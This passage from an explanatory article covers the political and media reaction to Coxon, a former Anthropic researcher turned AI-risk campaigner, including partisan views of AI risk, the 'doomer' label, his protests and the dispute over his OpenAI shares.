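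Dan Kahan found that people judge experts by whether the experts agree with their own side. AI was not an obviously partisan issue in 2023. By September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was sponsoring a bill to ban superintelligence, and President Trump had said that he had no concerns about extinction and then called such fears a hoax. If voters take their cue from these men, as Kahan's finding suggests they could, the gap should grow. But opinion had not split neatly by party. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and 44 per cent of voters on the right wanted a pause.

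Neither September poll can show whether the worry lasted, because both pollsters finished within ten days of the thread.

### From whistleblower to "Doomlord"

An Axios headline called Coxon a "whistleblower", although he had exposed no wrongdoing, and Gizmodo called him a "Doomlord". A post reprinted by Townhall placed him in the "EA cult", a label that most Americans, unlike political writers, would not have understood. Coxon told *Time* that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", because anyone could read the chief executives' own statements. He had a point, since by then "doomer" also described the views of Hinton, Amodei and a good part of Anthropic's staff.

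Lambert feared that the episode would make the argument more extreme. He thought people who want AI built quickly would dismiss every precaution as a doomer delusion, and that it would become harder to worry about cyberattacks without also predicting extinction. Campaigners were more pleased, and Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, urged more staff to object, and sometimes to resign and speak out, because companies fear losing the people they need.

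Coxon became a campaigner. IBTimes UK's *Former Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Escape Human Control* (2026) reported that he proposed AI rules for New York City in October. On 19 November, Anthropic's first day on the stock market, he joined protesters outside its offices and said that only political action would slow the companies down. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* quotes him telling an audience at Stanford University that month that he might have had more influence by staying at Anthropic to do safety research.

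At the same event, the political scientist Robert Reich asked Coxon why he had kept his OpenAI shares. "I like money, bro," Coxon answered. "I agree, it's blood money." After several days of mockery, he promised to give the value of the shares to AI safety organisations, but did not say which ones.

The exchange made him look less self-sacrificing than he had in September, but he had told Axios about these shares the day after he resigned. What the shares imply about his sincerity depends on how warnings affect a company's value. If his campaign lowered the value of OpenAI's shares, he was arguing against his own interests for two months, but if fear of AI is good advertising, as some of his critics say, he stood to profit until he promised to give the money away.
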